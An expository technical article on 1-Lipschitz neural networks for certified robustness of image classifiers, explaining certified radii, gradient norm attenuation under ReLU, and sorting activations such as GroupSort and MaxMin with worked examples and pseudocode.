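# Gradient-norm-preserving activations in 1-Lipschitz neural networks: GroupSort, MaxMin and Householder

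## What a 1-Lipschitz network is and what its activation must do

A 1-Lipschitz neural network is one whose output never changes by more than its input does. If two images are 0.1 apart, the network's outputs for them are at most 0.1 apart. Researchers build such networks mainly as image classifiers with provable stability. Running the network once on an image gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter the predicted class. A neural network alternates linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of learned weights, with nonlinear functions called activations. Gradient-norm-preserving activations are a small family that suits 1-Lipschitz networks better than the usual activations. Most of them sort their inputs (GroupSort, MaxMin) or reflect them (Householder).

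The proof matters because an attacker can change the class that most trained networks predict for a photograph by altering it too slightly for a person to notice. These altered inputs are called adversarial examples. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama pointed out in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (2018) that new attacks had repeatedly broken heuristic defences, and argued for guarantees instead.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) compares 1-Lipschitz networks with other ways to obtain a guarantee. Exact verification of a standard network is NP-complete, so it takes too much computation at useful sizes. Randomized smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of the input, works with any classifier, but its guarantee holds only with a stated probability and each prediction takes many runs. A 1-Lipschitz network needs one run, and its guarantee is deterministic. However, the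 constraint limits which functions the network can compute, and a good part of that limitation depends on the choice of activation.

### The Lipschitz constant and the composition rule

A function f is K-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖,

where the double bars stand for length in some chosen norm. The smallest K that works is the Lipschitz constant of f, written Lip(f). For a differentiable function with a single output it equals the greatest length that the gradient reaches anywhere, a standard fact that Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, include in their review. So the constant is a worst-case slope, and a designer who fixes it in advance gives the network a Lipschitz budget, the largest slope it may have. Setting the budget to 1 costs no generality, since multiplying the output by K turns a 1-Lipschitz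 function into a K-Lipschitz one.

Checking the inequality for a whole network directly is hard. Checking it layer by layer is easy, because the constants of successive layers multiply. Let g be one layer and f the next. Then

‖f(g(x)) − f(g(x′))‖ ≤ Lip(f) ‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ Lip(f) Lip(g) ‖x − x′‖.

If every layer is 1-Lipschitz, the product is 1 × 1 × … × 1, and the network is 1-Lipschitz whatever its depth.

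The product is only an upper limit, and it can be much too high. For example, if one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has constant 2 and the product is 4. Together, though, they leave every input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1. In a conventionally trained network, Tsuzuku and colleagues found that the product was about 40 times larger than the steepest slope they could find. In a network they had trained to account for the bound, the ratio was 1.4. This is why researchers build the limit into the network rather than measure it after training.

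### Linear layers, two norms and orthonormal weights

A linear layer computes Wx + b, with a weight matrix W and a bias vector b. The bias cancels when one output is subtracted from another, so only W affects how much the layer stretches the distance between two inputs. The amount of stretching depends on the norm used to measure length. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the maximum norm is the largest absolute entry, so the vector (3, −4) has Euclidean norm 5 and maximum norm 4.

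A 2-by-2 matrix W maps the Euclidean unit circle to an ellipse, and the half-lengths of the ellipse's axes are the singular values of W. The larger one is the spectral norm, the most that W stretches any vector in the Euclidean norm. A linear layer is 1-Lipschitz in that norm exactly when its spectral norm is at most one. In the maximum norm, the greatest stretch is the largest row sum of absolute values. The corresponding requirement, called the maximum-norm limit, is that no such sum exceeds one. Three small matrices show that neither requirement implies the other.

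| Rows of the matrix | Singular values | Largest absolute row sum | 1-Lipschitz, Euclidean | 1-Lipschitz, maximum norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 0.5) | 1 and 0.5 | 1 | yes | yes |
| (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) | 1 and 1 | 1.4 | yes | no |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | √2 and 0 | 1 | no | yes |

The second matrix is a rotation by about 53 degrees. It preserves Euclidean length, but it sends (1, −1) to (1.4, 0.2), which increases the maximum norm from 1 to 1.4. The third sends (1, 0) to (1, 1), which keeps the maximum norm at 1 but increases the Euclidean length from 1 to √2. A network built to be 1-Lipschitz in one norm is therefore not guaranteed to be 1-Lipschitz in the other.

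The first two matrices both meet the Euclidean limit, but the first halves lengths along its second axis, while the rotation preserves all lengths. A matrix like the rotation, whose singular values all equal one, has orthonormal weights. If it is square, it is called orthogonal, and its transpose is its inverse, so WᵀW = I, the identity matrix. If it has more rows than columns, its columns are perpendicular unit vectors and every input keeps its length. If it has fewer rows than columns, its rows are perpendicular unit vectors, and the layer preserves length along some directions and maps the others to zero.

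Orthonormality is a stronger condition than a spectral norm of one, since it fixes all the singular values and not just the largest. Anil, Lucas and Grosse showed in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (2019) that the stronger condition excludes none of the functions of most interest, which have slope exactly one almost everywhere (everywhere except on a set of zero volume). If a network whose weight matrices have spectral norms of at most one computes a single score with this property, orthonormal matrices can replace all its weight matrices without changing the function it computes. Several training methods enforce orthonormality, but they require extra computation.

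The activation must also be 1-Lipschitz, which on its own is a mild condition. ReLU, the most common activation, which replaces negative values with zero, and the hyperbolic tangent both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Luo and colleagues give a constant of about 1.13 for GELU, which is also popular, so it would need scaling down.

### From margin to certified radius

A classifier outputs one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. The margin is the gap between the two highest scores. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the margin gives a lower bound on how far the input must move before the prediction changes.

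Suppose an attacker moves the input by a Euclidean distance of at most ε. Write a for the resulting change in the winner's score and b for the change in some rival's score. The whole output vector moves by at most ε, so a² + b² ≤ ε². The winner's lead over that rival shrinks by b − a. Under the constraint this quantity is largest when the two changes are equal and opposite, a = −ε/√2 and b = ε/√2, which gives a loss of √2·ε. The prediction therefore cannot change as long as √2·ε is smaller than the margin, and the certified radius is

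margin / √2,

or margin / (K√2) for a network with constant K.

If an image scores 1.3 for "cat", 0.8 for "dog" and less for everything else, the margin is 0.5 and the certified radius is 0.5 / 1.414 ≈ 0.354. The usual test radius for small colour images is 36/255 ≈ 0.141, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Certification at that radius requires a margin of about 0.2, so this prediction is certified. It is also certified at 72/255 ≈ 0.282, the next common radius, but not at 108/255 ≈ 0.424.

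Wong, Schmidt and colleagues introduced the radius 36/255 in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (2018) to get a Euclidean ball with about the same volume as a maximum-norm ball of radius 2/255. Their formula multiplies the maximum-norm radius by √(d/π), which gives 36/255 if d is 1,024, the number of pixels in a 32-by-32 image. Counting the three colour channels separately would have given about 62/255, so the radius is best read as a convention. It is also small, since a perturbation of that size spread evenly over all 3,072 colour values changes each by about two thirds of one step on the 0-to-255 scale.

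A large margin does not guarantee robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues plotted the margin around one photograph for two classifiers. The margin of an ordinary 56-layer network fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07. The 1-Lipschitz network had a margin of only 0.34, but this gave it a certified radius of about 0.24.

The factor √2 is the best possible if only the Lipschitz constant is known. For example, the function that maps a number x to the scores x/√2 and −x/√2 is 1-Lipschitz. Its margin at a positive x is √2·x, and the prediction flips at zero, which is exactly margin/√2 away. A certifier that uses the network's weights can sometimes do better by bounding the top class's lead over each other class separately, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes. But if the last weight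 matrix has orthonormal rows, the difference between any two rows has length √2, and the separate bounds give the same factor.

In the maximum norm, both scores can move by the full ε at once, so the margin can shrink by 2ε and the certified radius is half the margin. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) proves the rule for the whole family of such norms. Anil and colleagues print the maximum-norm condition with ε/2 in place of 2ε, which would overstate the radius fourfold. All these results assume exact arithmetic, so a certifier that uses rounded arithmetic needs extra care for them to hold.

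### Clean and certified accuracy

Two percentages summarise a classifier of this kind. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that it classifies correctly. Certified accuracy at a radius ε is the share that it classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, and it falls as ε grows.

The second definition needs the word "correctly" because a certificate guarantees only that a prediction is stable. A network that confidently classifies a cat as a dog can be validly certified to do the same for every nearby image. Certified accuracy is also a lower bound on robust accuracy, because an input that misses the threshold may still be stable.

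*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports a 1-Lipschitz network with 85.0% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Its certified accuracy is 73.2% at a perturbation radius of 36/255, 58.8% at 72/255 and 43.3% at 108/255. A larger version, trained with added computer-generated images, reaches 92.7% clean accuracy and 81.7% certified accuracy at 36/255. The first network labels about 12 in 100 images correctly without a proof that the label would survive a perturbation of 36/255. Some of those images are close to a decision boundary. Others may be farther from one than the network's margin shows, and the choice of activation can affect this gap.

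### What happens to the gradient

Backpropagation starts from the gradient of the training loss with respect to the network's output and carries it back through the layers one at a time. Each layer has a Jacobian J, the matrix of partial derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs. If g is the gradient at a layer's output, the gradient at its input is Jᵀg.

A differentiable 1-Lipschitz layer has a Jacobian with spectral norm at most one, and transposing a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged. So

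‖Jᵀg‖ ≤ ‖g‖

in the Euclidean norm. The gradient can keep its length or lose some, and no later step can restore what it has lost. With the rotation from the table as the layer, the gradient (1, 0) becomes (0.6, −0.8) and is still of length 1. With the first matrix, (0, 1) becomes (0, 0.5). Small losses add up quickly: if every layer keeps 90% of the length, about 35% is left after ten layers and 12% after twenty. Li and colleagues call this gradient norm attenuation.

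The shrinkage can reduce the certified radius as well as slow learning. If the same backward pass starts from a single output score instead of the loss, with g = 1, it gives the gradient of that score at the input. The length of this gradient is the network's slope at that point. If the length has dropped to 0.35, the network has a slope of 0.35 where the Lipschitz bound allows 1, but the certificate is still based on the bound of 1. Consider a two-class network with one score, positive for one class and negative for the other, whose certified radius is the absolute value of the score. At a point one unit from the decision boundary, a score that climbs at slope 1 reaches 1 and certifies the whole distance. A score that climbs at slope 0.35 certifies about a third of it, though the boundary is in the same place.

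The remedy that Anil and colleagues proposed is to make every layer gradient norm preserving. In the strict form of the definition, which Li and colleagues use, a layer has this property if

‖Jᵀg‖ = ‖g‖ for every vector g.

For a layer with as many outputs as inputs, this condition means that J is orthogonal. A layer with more outputs than inputs cannot meet it for every g, because Jᵀ then maps into a space of lower dimension. A looser version requires equality only for gradients that can occur. A network built from layers that satisfy the strict condition also satisfies it, and is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the Euclidean norm.

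Orthogonal weights preserve the gradient's norm through the linear layers, but a stack of linear layers is itself one linear map and can only separate classes with flat boundaries. The activation must therefore be nonlinear, and its Jacobian must preserve length. That rules out ReLU, which multiplies the gradient by zero wherever its input is negative. An activation that acts on each value separately has a diagonal Jacobian, so its slope must be +1 or −1 wherever it is differentiable. An activation that mixes several values can apply different orthogonal matrices in neighboring regions, provided they give the same output along the shared border so that the function stays continuous.

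## Why ReLU wastes part of the permitted slope

The absolute value function |x| is about the simplest nonlinear function that is everywhere as steep as a 1-Lipschitz constraint allows. Its slope is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. An ordinary network computes it exactly with two ReLU units, but if every layer must have a spectral norm of at most one, the same two units give only |x|/2.

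### The absolute value by hand

ReLU(x) gives the right half of |x| and ReLU(−x) the left half, so

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

In network form, the first weight matrix W₁ is a column with entries 1 and −1, and the second, W₂, is the row (1, 1). W₁ maps the input 3 to (3, −3), ReLU turns this into (3, 0), and W₂ adds the entries to give 3.

Both matrices break the limit. W₁ sends the number 1 to (1, −1), which has length √2, and W₂ sends the unit vector (1/√2, 1/√2) to √2. Each therefore has spectral norm √2 and has to be divided by it:

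W₁ = (1/√2, −1/√2)ᵀ and W₂ = (1/√2, 1/√2).

The input 3 now becomes (2.12, −2.12), then (2.12, 0), and finally 1.5. For every x the output is |x|/2.

The unscaled network was already 1-Lipschitz. W₂ stretches a vector by the full √2 only if its two entries are equal, and here one of them is always zero. Multiplying the layers' constants ignores this and gives a bound of 2. *Optimal Deep Nonparametric Regression with Uniformly Bounded Lipschitz Constants* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where the bound is far looser, a triangular hat function with slope one, also made of two opposed ReLU units. Applying it m times in a row gives the same function as applying it once, but the bound grows to 2ᵐ. The paper defines a tighter product that accounts for units that are never active together, and this product is exactly 1 in both cases. The usual layer-by-layer rule doesn't account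 for such units, so the weights have to shrink.

Adding more units to the hidden layer does not let a ReLU network represent |x|. A unit with incoming weight wᵢ and outgoing weight uᵢ changes the slope of the output by |uᵢwᵢ| at the point where it switches on. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, these changes sum to at most the length of u times the length of w. Both lengths are at most one, so the total change is at most one, but the slope of |x| changes by 2 at zero. *Approximation of Lipschitz Functions using Deep Spline Neural Networks* (Neumayer, Goujon and colleagues, 2022) uses this argument to bound what one hidden layer can represent at any width.

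It also limits how closely the network can approximate |x|. For any such network f, the quantity f(1) + f(−1) − 2f(0) is at most 1, but for |x| it is 2, so f must have an error of at least 1/4 at one of those three points. The function |x|/2 + 1/4 has exactly this maximum error on the interval from −1 to 1, so no such network with one hidden layer does better.

### The loss over many layers

In backpropagation, ReLU deletes the gradient's entries at the inactive units, those whose input is negative. Suppose that the weights are orthogonal, so that the linear layers lose nothing, and that the inactive units carry half of the gradient's squared length at every layer. The gradient's length then falls by a factor of √2 per layer. After ten layers it is

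(1/√2)¹⁰ = 1/32

of what it was, and after twenty layers about a thousandth.

The assumption of one half is reasonable for random weights, where a unit is as likely to be positive as negative and the gradient is spread evenly over the units. It is too pessimistic for a trained network, because training can keep the important units positive. Anil and colleagues saw this in classifiers of handwritten digits. Without a Lipschitz limit, almost no unit was active on more than 40% of the training images. With tighter limits, units were active more often, and in the most extreme case about 10% were active on every image. Such a unit passes on the whole gradient but adds no nonlinearity. The ReLU network thus kept much of its slope (about 8 of a permitted 10) partly by behaving more like a linear function.

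Ordinary ReLU networks with random weights also lose half the squared length at each layer, and the standard remedy is to make the initial weights larger by a factor of √2. A 1-Lipschitz network cannot use this remedy, because an orthogonal matrix already has the maximum permitted spectral norm of 1, and scaling it would raise that norm to √2. Multiplying the final output by 32 would restore the slope, but it would also raise the guaranteed Lipschitz constant to 32. The margin would grow by the same factor, so the certified radius, which depends on the ratio of the margin to the constant, would not change.

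### Full slope everywhere forces a linear function

The decay estimate depends on an assumption about how many units are inactive, but Anil and colleagues proved a result that doesn't. It applies to networks with a single output, weight matrices with spectral norms of at most one, and activations that are elementwise, monotonic and 1-Lipschitz. If the gradient of such a network has length one almost everywhere, the network computes a linear function, possibly plus a constant.

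For the proof, let z(x) be the vector of inputs to the last activation φ, and let w be the last weight matrix, which is a single row. The output is f(x) = Σ wᵢφ(zᵢ(x)) + b.

1. By the chain rule, the gradient of f, written as a row, is wDJ. Here J is the Jacobian of z, and D contains the slopes dᵢ = φ′(zᵢ). D is diagonal because the activation is elementwise.

2. J is a product of weight matrices and activation Jacobians, all with spectral norms of at most one, so its own norm is at most one. Therefore 1 = ‖wDJ‖ ≤ ‖wD‖ ≤ ‖w‖ ≤ 1. The chain begins and ends with 1, so every inequality in it is an equality, and ‖wD‖ = ‖w‖ = 1. This step uses the limit on the weights and the assumption that the gradient has length one.

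3. Squaring and subtracting gives Σ wᵢ²(1 − dᵢ²) = 0. No term is negative, because a 1-Lipschitz activation has slopes between −1 and 1. Every term is therefore zero, so each unit either has weight wᵢ = 0 and does not affect the output, or has slope +1 or −1.

4. A monotonic activation cannot have slope +1 in one place and −1 in another. Take it to be increasing, so that dᵢ = 1 for almost every input. The difference φ(zᵢ(x)) − zᵢ(x) then has zero gradient almost everywhere, and since it is Lipschitz it must be constant. On every unit that matters, the activation does nothing but add a constant.

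5. The output is therefore a linear function of z, and the last two weight matrices merge into one row of norm at most one. The shorter network satisfies the same conditions, so the argument applies again, until a single linear layer is left.

Dropping one of the conditions allows the network to compute nonlinear functions. Without the weight limit, the unscaled W₁ and W₂ compute |x|. If the activation doesn't have to be monotonic, it can be the absolute value. An activation that doesn't act elementwise can have a non-diagonal Jacobian, and a network using MaxMin, which sorts pairs of values, can compute |x| exactly.

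The theorem also requires a single output. A network with two outputs can compute (x₁, ReLU(x₂)) on a bounded region, and this function is not linear even though its Jacobian has spectral norm one everywhere. The theorem still applies to the margin between two given classes, because the margin is a single number, and dividing it by √2 gives the output of a network whose last weight matrix is a single row of length at most one. So if the margin between "cat" and "dog" changes at the full permitted rate everywhere, it is linear, and the boundary between the two classes is flat.

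Neumayer and colleagues sharpened the result for ReLU. A ReLU network computes a piecewise linear function, and under the same weight limit, a network with one output can have a slope of magnitude one on at most one of its linear pieces. This excludes |x|, which has two such pieces, and also the triangular hat.

### Replacing the weights by orthonormal ones

Anil and colleagues' second theorem, mentioned earlier, lets orthonormal matrices replace the weights of a norm-limited network whose single score has slope one almost everywhere. By the first theorem, ReLU networks of this kind compute only linear functions, so the second theorem is of interest for other activations.

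In the proof, g is the gradient of the final score at the output of a layer with weight matrix W. The gradient still has length one when it reaches the input, so Wᵀ must preserve the length of g. This means g has no component along any left singular vector of W whose singular value is below one. Raising those singular values to one therefore changes the layer's output only in directions orthogonal to g, which doesn't change the final score.

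This argument has a gap because it covers the gradient only at values that the original network reaches, and raising a singular value can move the layer's output to new values. For example, suppose the first matrix keeps x₁ and multiplies x₂ by zero, and the later layers take absolute values and output the larger of the two. The network computes |x₁|, which has slope one. Raising the zero to one changes the function to the larger of |x₁| and |x₂|. Also changing a sign in the second weight matrix restores |x₁|, so the theorem may hold if one chooses the matrices more freely. The published proof is best read as a sketch that gives a good reason to try orthonormal weights.

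### The maximum-norm limit

A year before these theorems, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) reported a similar problem with the maximum-norm limit on row sums in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. W₁ already meets this limit, since each of its rows has one entry of size one. The row W₂ = (1, 1) sums to 2 and must be halved, so the network again computes |x|/2.

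Huster and colleagues proved that no ReLU network of any depth does better under this limit. They measure how much a function's slope changes along a line, then add the absolute value of the slope at each far end. This is the same as treating the slope as starting and ending at zero. For |x|, the slope goes from 0 to −1, then to +1, then back to 0, for a total change of 4. A straight line with slope s has a total of 2|s|.

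No unit in any layer can have a total above 2. A weighted sum of functions has at most the weighted sum of their totals, and the weights in a row sum to at most one. ReLU does not increase the total either. Suppose a function enters a dip below zero with slope −a and leaves it with slope b. Its slope changes by at least a + b across the dip. ReLU flattens the dip, so the slope goes from −a to 0 and then from 0 to b, a change of exactly a + b. Since c|x| has a total of 4c, c can be at most 1/2.

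Adding corners lowers the slope that the network can reach. A zigzag with n corners and slopes of ±s has a total of 2s(n + 1), so s can be at most 1/(n + 1). A W-shaped curve has three corners, so it can reach at most a quarter of the permitted slope. Neumayer and colleagues concluded more generally that these networks cannot even approximate some functions that are 1-Lipschitz in the maximum norm.

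Huster and colleagues trained digit classifiers with 500 hidden ReLU units and penalised the product of the layers' norms. A stronger penalty at first widened the range of certified perturbations, but beyond some point it only reduced clean accuracy. Extra layers helped little. The same pattern appeared on the training images, which suggests that the networks could not fit the data well enough. Training difficulties may also have contributed, since they reported that deeper networks were hard to optimise with the maximum-norm penalty.

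They also claimed that their limit holds for the Euclidean norm, arguing that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its largest absolute row sum. This inequality fails for the column (1, 1)ᵀ, whose row sums are both 1 but whose spectral norm is √2.

### What depth can recover in the Euclidean norm

The claim is false as well as badly supported. Goujon (2026), in *Universality of certifiably 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks*, proved that plain ReLU networks with spectral norms of at most one can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function arbitrarily closely on a bounded region, including functions with several outputs. The proof has been checked in the Lean proof assistant. The result is consistent with the theorem of Anil and colleagues, which rules out computing |x| exactly but does not limit how closely a network can approximate it.

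For the absolute value, the idea can be shown in a plane, with the input x at the point (x, 0). The first step projects this point perpendicularly onto a ray that rises from the origin at 30° to the right if x is positive, or onto the mirror image of that ray if x is negative. The point (1, 0) lands at a distance of cos 30° ≈ 0.87 from the origin. A second projection, onto rays at 60°, reduces the distance to 0.75, and a third, onto the vertical axis, reduces it to 0.65. Positive and negative inputs now lie on the same upward ray, at height 0.65|x|.

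Each projection consists of a rotation, a ReLU layer and a rotation back. A constant shift keeps the other coordinate in ReLU's active range. No weight matrix exceeds the limit. Two such projections, one for each sign of x, make up one turn.

ReLU removes only the part of the vector that is perpendicular to the new ray, and this part is small if the turn is small. With J equal turns, the final slope is cos(90°/J) to the power J, which is 0.5 for two turns, 0.88 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Enough layers can therefore make the waste in the Euclidean norm as small as desired, but this construction needs some 200 ReLU layers to get within about 1% of a function that an unconstrained network computes with two units.

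Goujon's theorem allows any width and depth, and does not show that training would find such networks. Experiments by Anil and colleagues suggest that training does not find them easily. They trained networks to output a high value at the centre of a sphere of radius one and low values on its surface. The largest possible average drop from centre to surface is 1, which a cone with slope one achieves. In 128 dimensions, ReLU networks reached a drop of 0.51 with a depth of three and 0.60 with a depth of seven. In 512 dimensions, the same increase in depth raised the drop only from 0.46 to 0.49.

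The theorem covers plain feed-forward networks but not residual layers, which add their input back to their result, so using residual layers is another way around it. One of the residual designs that Brau and colleagues list becomes x − 2·ReLU(x) in its simplest case. This equals −|x|, which has the full permitted slope of magnitude 1 everywhere except at 0.

### What a classifier loses

A classifier does not need slope one everywhere, so the objection that the theorem concerns a goal no one has in practice is partly right. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues) shows that dividing all of a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing any prediction. A low slope therefore does not restrict which decision boundaries are possible.

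A smaller slope reduces the certified distance in proportion. For example, if the decision boundary consists of the points −1 and 1, the score |x| − 1 certifies the full distance from x to the boundary. Under the spectral-norm limit, one hidden ReLU layer can compute the score (|x| − 1)/2, which makes the same predictions but certifies half that distance.

Béthune and colleagues also show that the ideal score has slope one almost everywhere. It is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, and its certificate equals the true distance. However, certified accuracy at a fixed radius ε doesn't require slope one almost everywhere. A score that has slope one within ε of the boundary and is flat beyond that certifies the same inputs at that radius. Its gradient is zero over much of the space, so the theorem of Anil and colleagues does not apply to it.

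The sharper result of Neumayer and colleagues rules out this score for a plain ReLU network under the spectral-norm limit. Such a network can have only one linear piece at full slope, but this score has two, with slope −1 near the boundary point −1 and slope +1 near the point 1. More generally, the network can reach the full permitted slope only where its decision boundary lies along a single flat surface. Everywhere else on the boundary, its score rises more slowly than the limit allows.

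## Sorting activations: GroupSort, MaxMin and FullSort

Unlike ReLU, an activation that only rearranges a layer's values preserves the gradient's norm, and it is still nonlinear if the order depends on the input. Sorting is the simplest example. Chernodub and Nowicki (2016) introduced an activation that sorts values in pairs in *Norm-preserving Orthogonal Permutation Linear Unit Activation Functions (OPLU)*. Anil and colleagues generalised it to GroupSort, which splits a layer's n values into groups of k and sorts each group. Groups of two give MaxMin, the same function as OPLU, and one group containing the whole layer gives FullSort.

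Suppose a layer produces the values (3, −1, 0.5, 2). MaxMin sorts the pairs (3, −1) and (0.5, 2) separately, larger value first, and outputs (3, −1, 2, 0.5). FullSort sorts all four values together and outputs (3, 2, 0.5, −1).

Anil and colleagues sort in ascending order, while González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026), in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*, put the larger value first, as here. Networks with either order can compute the same functions, since reordering the columns of the next weight matrix converts one into the other.

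In the MaxMin pseudocode below, `a` holds the activation's inputs and `g` holds the gradient passed back from the next layer.

```
forward(a):                      # a has an even number of entries, n
    for i = 1, 3, 5, ..., n-1:
        swap[i] = (a[i] < a[i+1])
        if swap[i]:  z[i], z[i+1] = a[i+1], a[i]
        else:        z[i], z[i+1] = a[i], a[i+1]
    return z, swap

backward(g, swap):
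    for i = 1, 3, 5, ..., n-1:
        if swap[i]:  d[i], d[i+1] = g[i+1], g[i]
        else:        d[i], d[i+1] = g[i], g[i+1]
    return d
```

### The gradient through a swap

Suppose the gradient at the output in the example is (0.1, 0.6, −0.4, 0.2). The first two entries go back to the first two inputs. The third output came from the fourth input and the fourth output from the third, so −0.4 goes to the fourth input and 0.2 to the third. The gradient at the input is (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, −0.4), which has the same entries in a different order, so its length is still 0.75. ReLU would have replaced the 0.6 with 0, because the second input is negative, and shortened the gradient to 0.46.

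The Jacobian at this input has the rows (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 0). It is a permutation matrix, so multiplying a vector by it only reorders the entries. This preserves every p-norm, including the Euclidean and maximum norms, so GroupSort suits networks built for either of the two.

The same fact makes GroupSort 1-Lipschitz. Along the line segment between two inputs, the sorting order changes only finitely many times, and between changes the activation is a fixed permutation. The image of the segment is therefore a connected path of the same length, so the two outputs are no farther apart than the inputs.

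When two values in a group are equal, swapping them changes nothing, so the output is continuous there. But the Jacobian jumps from one permutation to another and is undefined at the tie. An implementation has to choose a value for it, and Chernodub and Nowicki leave equal values in place. Either permutation preserves the gradient's length, but splitting the gradient evenly between the tied inputs can shrink it. Even splitting multiplies the gradient by a 2-by-2 matrix whose entries are all 1/2, which turns (1, −1) into (0, 0). Ties are rare unless two units have the same weights and biases.

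With groups of two, the backward pass can reuse the forward permutation because a swap is its own inverse. In larger groups, the inverse can differ. For example, sorting (2, 1, 3) into (3, 2, 1) moves all three values around a cycle, so the backward pass has to move the gradient around the cycle the other way. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) points out that a single layer of some residual networks can reproduce MaxMin but not a sort of three values. Such a layer takes a step down the gradient of a function, and that step always has a symmetric Jacobian.

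### What the first experiments tested

Chernodub and Nowicki wanted to stop gradients from vanishing in very deep networks and in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights at every step of a sequence. They were not trying to certify robustness. They considered the absolute value, which also preserves the gradient's norm, but rejected it, arguing that non-monotonic activations converge poorly, a claim they didn't report testing.

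Their first experiment used a small convolutional network to classify MNIST handwritten digits. Over ten training runs, the mean accuracy was 99.06% with OPLU, 99.10% with ReLU and 99.07% with the hyperbolic tangent. The network had only one activation layer to replace, and its weights were not orthogonal, so the result shows little except that sorting does not noticeably reduce accuracy in an ordinary network.

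The second experiment is more relevant to OPLU's purpose. A recurrent network with 100 hidden units read a sequence of random numbers and had to output the sum of the two that were marked. ReLU networks failed to train. OPLU and the hyperbolic tangent both had mean success rates above 98% on sequences of 30 and 50 numbers. OPLU's rate fell to 82% at 70 numbers and 15% at 100, while the hyperbolic tangent's fell to 90% and 53%.

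Chernodub and Nowicki could not explain the failure at 100 steps, since the gradient norm they measured at the start of training was constant over all 100. One possible cause is that the weights stopped being orthogonal during training. The two researchers made them orthogonal at the start but describe no step that kept them so.

### The absolute value, exactly

Under the spectral-norm limit, a ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute only |x|/2. MaxMin computes |x| with weights of the same size:

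W₁ = (1/√2, −1/√2)ᵀ and W₂ = (1/√2, −1/√2).

The input −3 becomes (−2.12, 2.12), which MaxMin swaps to (2.12, −2.12). W₂ then subtracts the second value from the first and divides by √2, which gives 3. The input 3 becomes (2.12, −2.12), which MaxMin leaves unchanged, so the output is also 3. Both matrices have spectral norm one.

The maximum-norm limit requires different weights, because the absolute entries of the row W₂ sum to √2. González-Sanz and colleagues map x to (x, −x), sort the pair, and keep the larger value. Both matrices meet the limit, since each row of the first has one entry of size one and the second is (1, 0). As in the ReLU network, these unscaled weights break the spectral-norm limit.

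### Converting between MaxMin and the absolute value

The example turns MaxMin into an absolute value. The reverse is also possible, because the larger and smaller of two numbers are their average plus and minus half their distance:

max(x, y) = (x + y)/2 + |x − y|/2,
min(x, y) = (x + y)/2 − |x − y|/2.

Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, write MaxMin on a pair (x, y) as three steps. The first multiplies the pair by the matrix M with rows (1/√2, 1/√2) and (1/√2, −1/√2), which gives u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2. The second keeps u and replaces v with |v|, which is β-Abs with β = 1/2. The third multiplies by M again. For the pair (0.5, 2), u is 1.77 and v is −1.06. The second step changes v to 1.06, and the third gives (2, 0.5).

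M is orthogonal, so it can merge with the weight matrices on either side without raising their spectral norms, and the conversion adds no layers. In the other direction, each absolute value becomes a pair, so a layer may need twice as many units.

If the activation has to take the absolute value of every channel, u loses its sign wherever it is negative. Adding a constant B large enough to keep u + B positive prevents this, and subtracting B/√2 from both outputs at the end removes the constant. Anil and colleagues print a different correction, subtracting √2·B from the first output only, which gives the wrong result. This method works only on a bounded set of inputs, because otherwise no B is large enough.

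*Improving Lipschitz-Constrained Neural Networks by Learning Activation Functions* (2022) extends the equivalence by showing that, on any closed and bounded set, networks under the spectral-norm limit represent the same functions whether they use the absolute value, GroupSort, Householder activations or PReLU, a variant of ReLU with a trainable slope for negative inputs. ReLU networks represent only some of these functions. The Householder activation reflects its input across a trainable hyperplane, and *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) gives the setting that makes it equal to MaxMin.

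None of this carries over to the maximum norm, where M exceeds the limit because the absolute values in each of its rows sum to √2. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* that if a network under the maximum-norm limit has activations that act on each value separately, its estimate of the larger of two numbers is wrong by at least 1/4 somewhere on the unit square. This holds for any network size and any 1-Lipschitz activation, including the absolute value. So in this norm, an activation can preserve gradient norm, as the absolute value does, and still be unable to represent functions that sorting can.

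### Converting between MaxMin and FullSort

FullSort can imitate MaxMin if large biases keep the pairs apart. In the example no value exceeds 3 in size. Adding 10 to the first pair turns (3, −1, 0.5, 2) into (13, 9, 0.5, 2), FullSort gives (13, 9, 2, 0.5), and subtracting 10 from the first two entries gives (3, −1, 2, 0.5), as MaxMin does. In general,

MaxMin(x) = FullSort(x + b) − b,

where the two entries of b within a pair are equal and different pairs are far enough apart.

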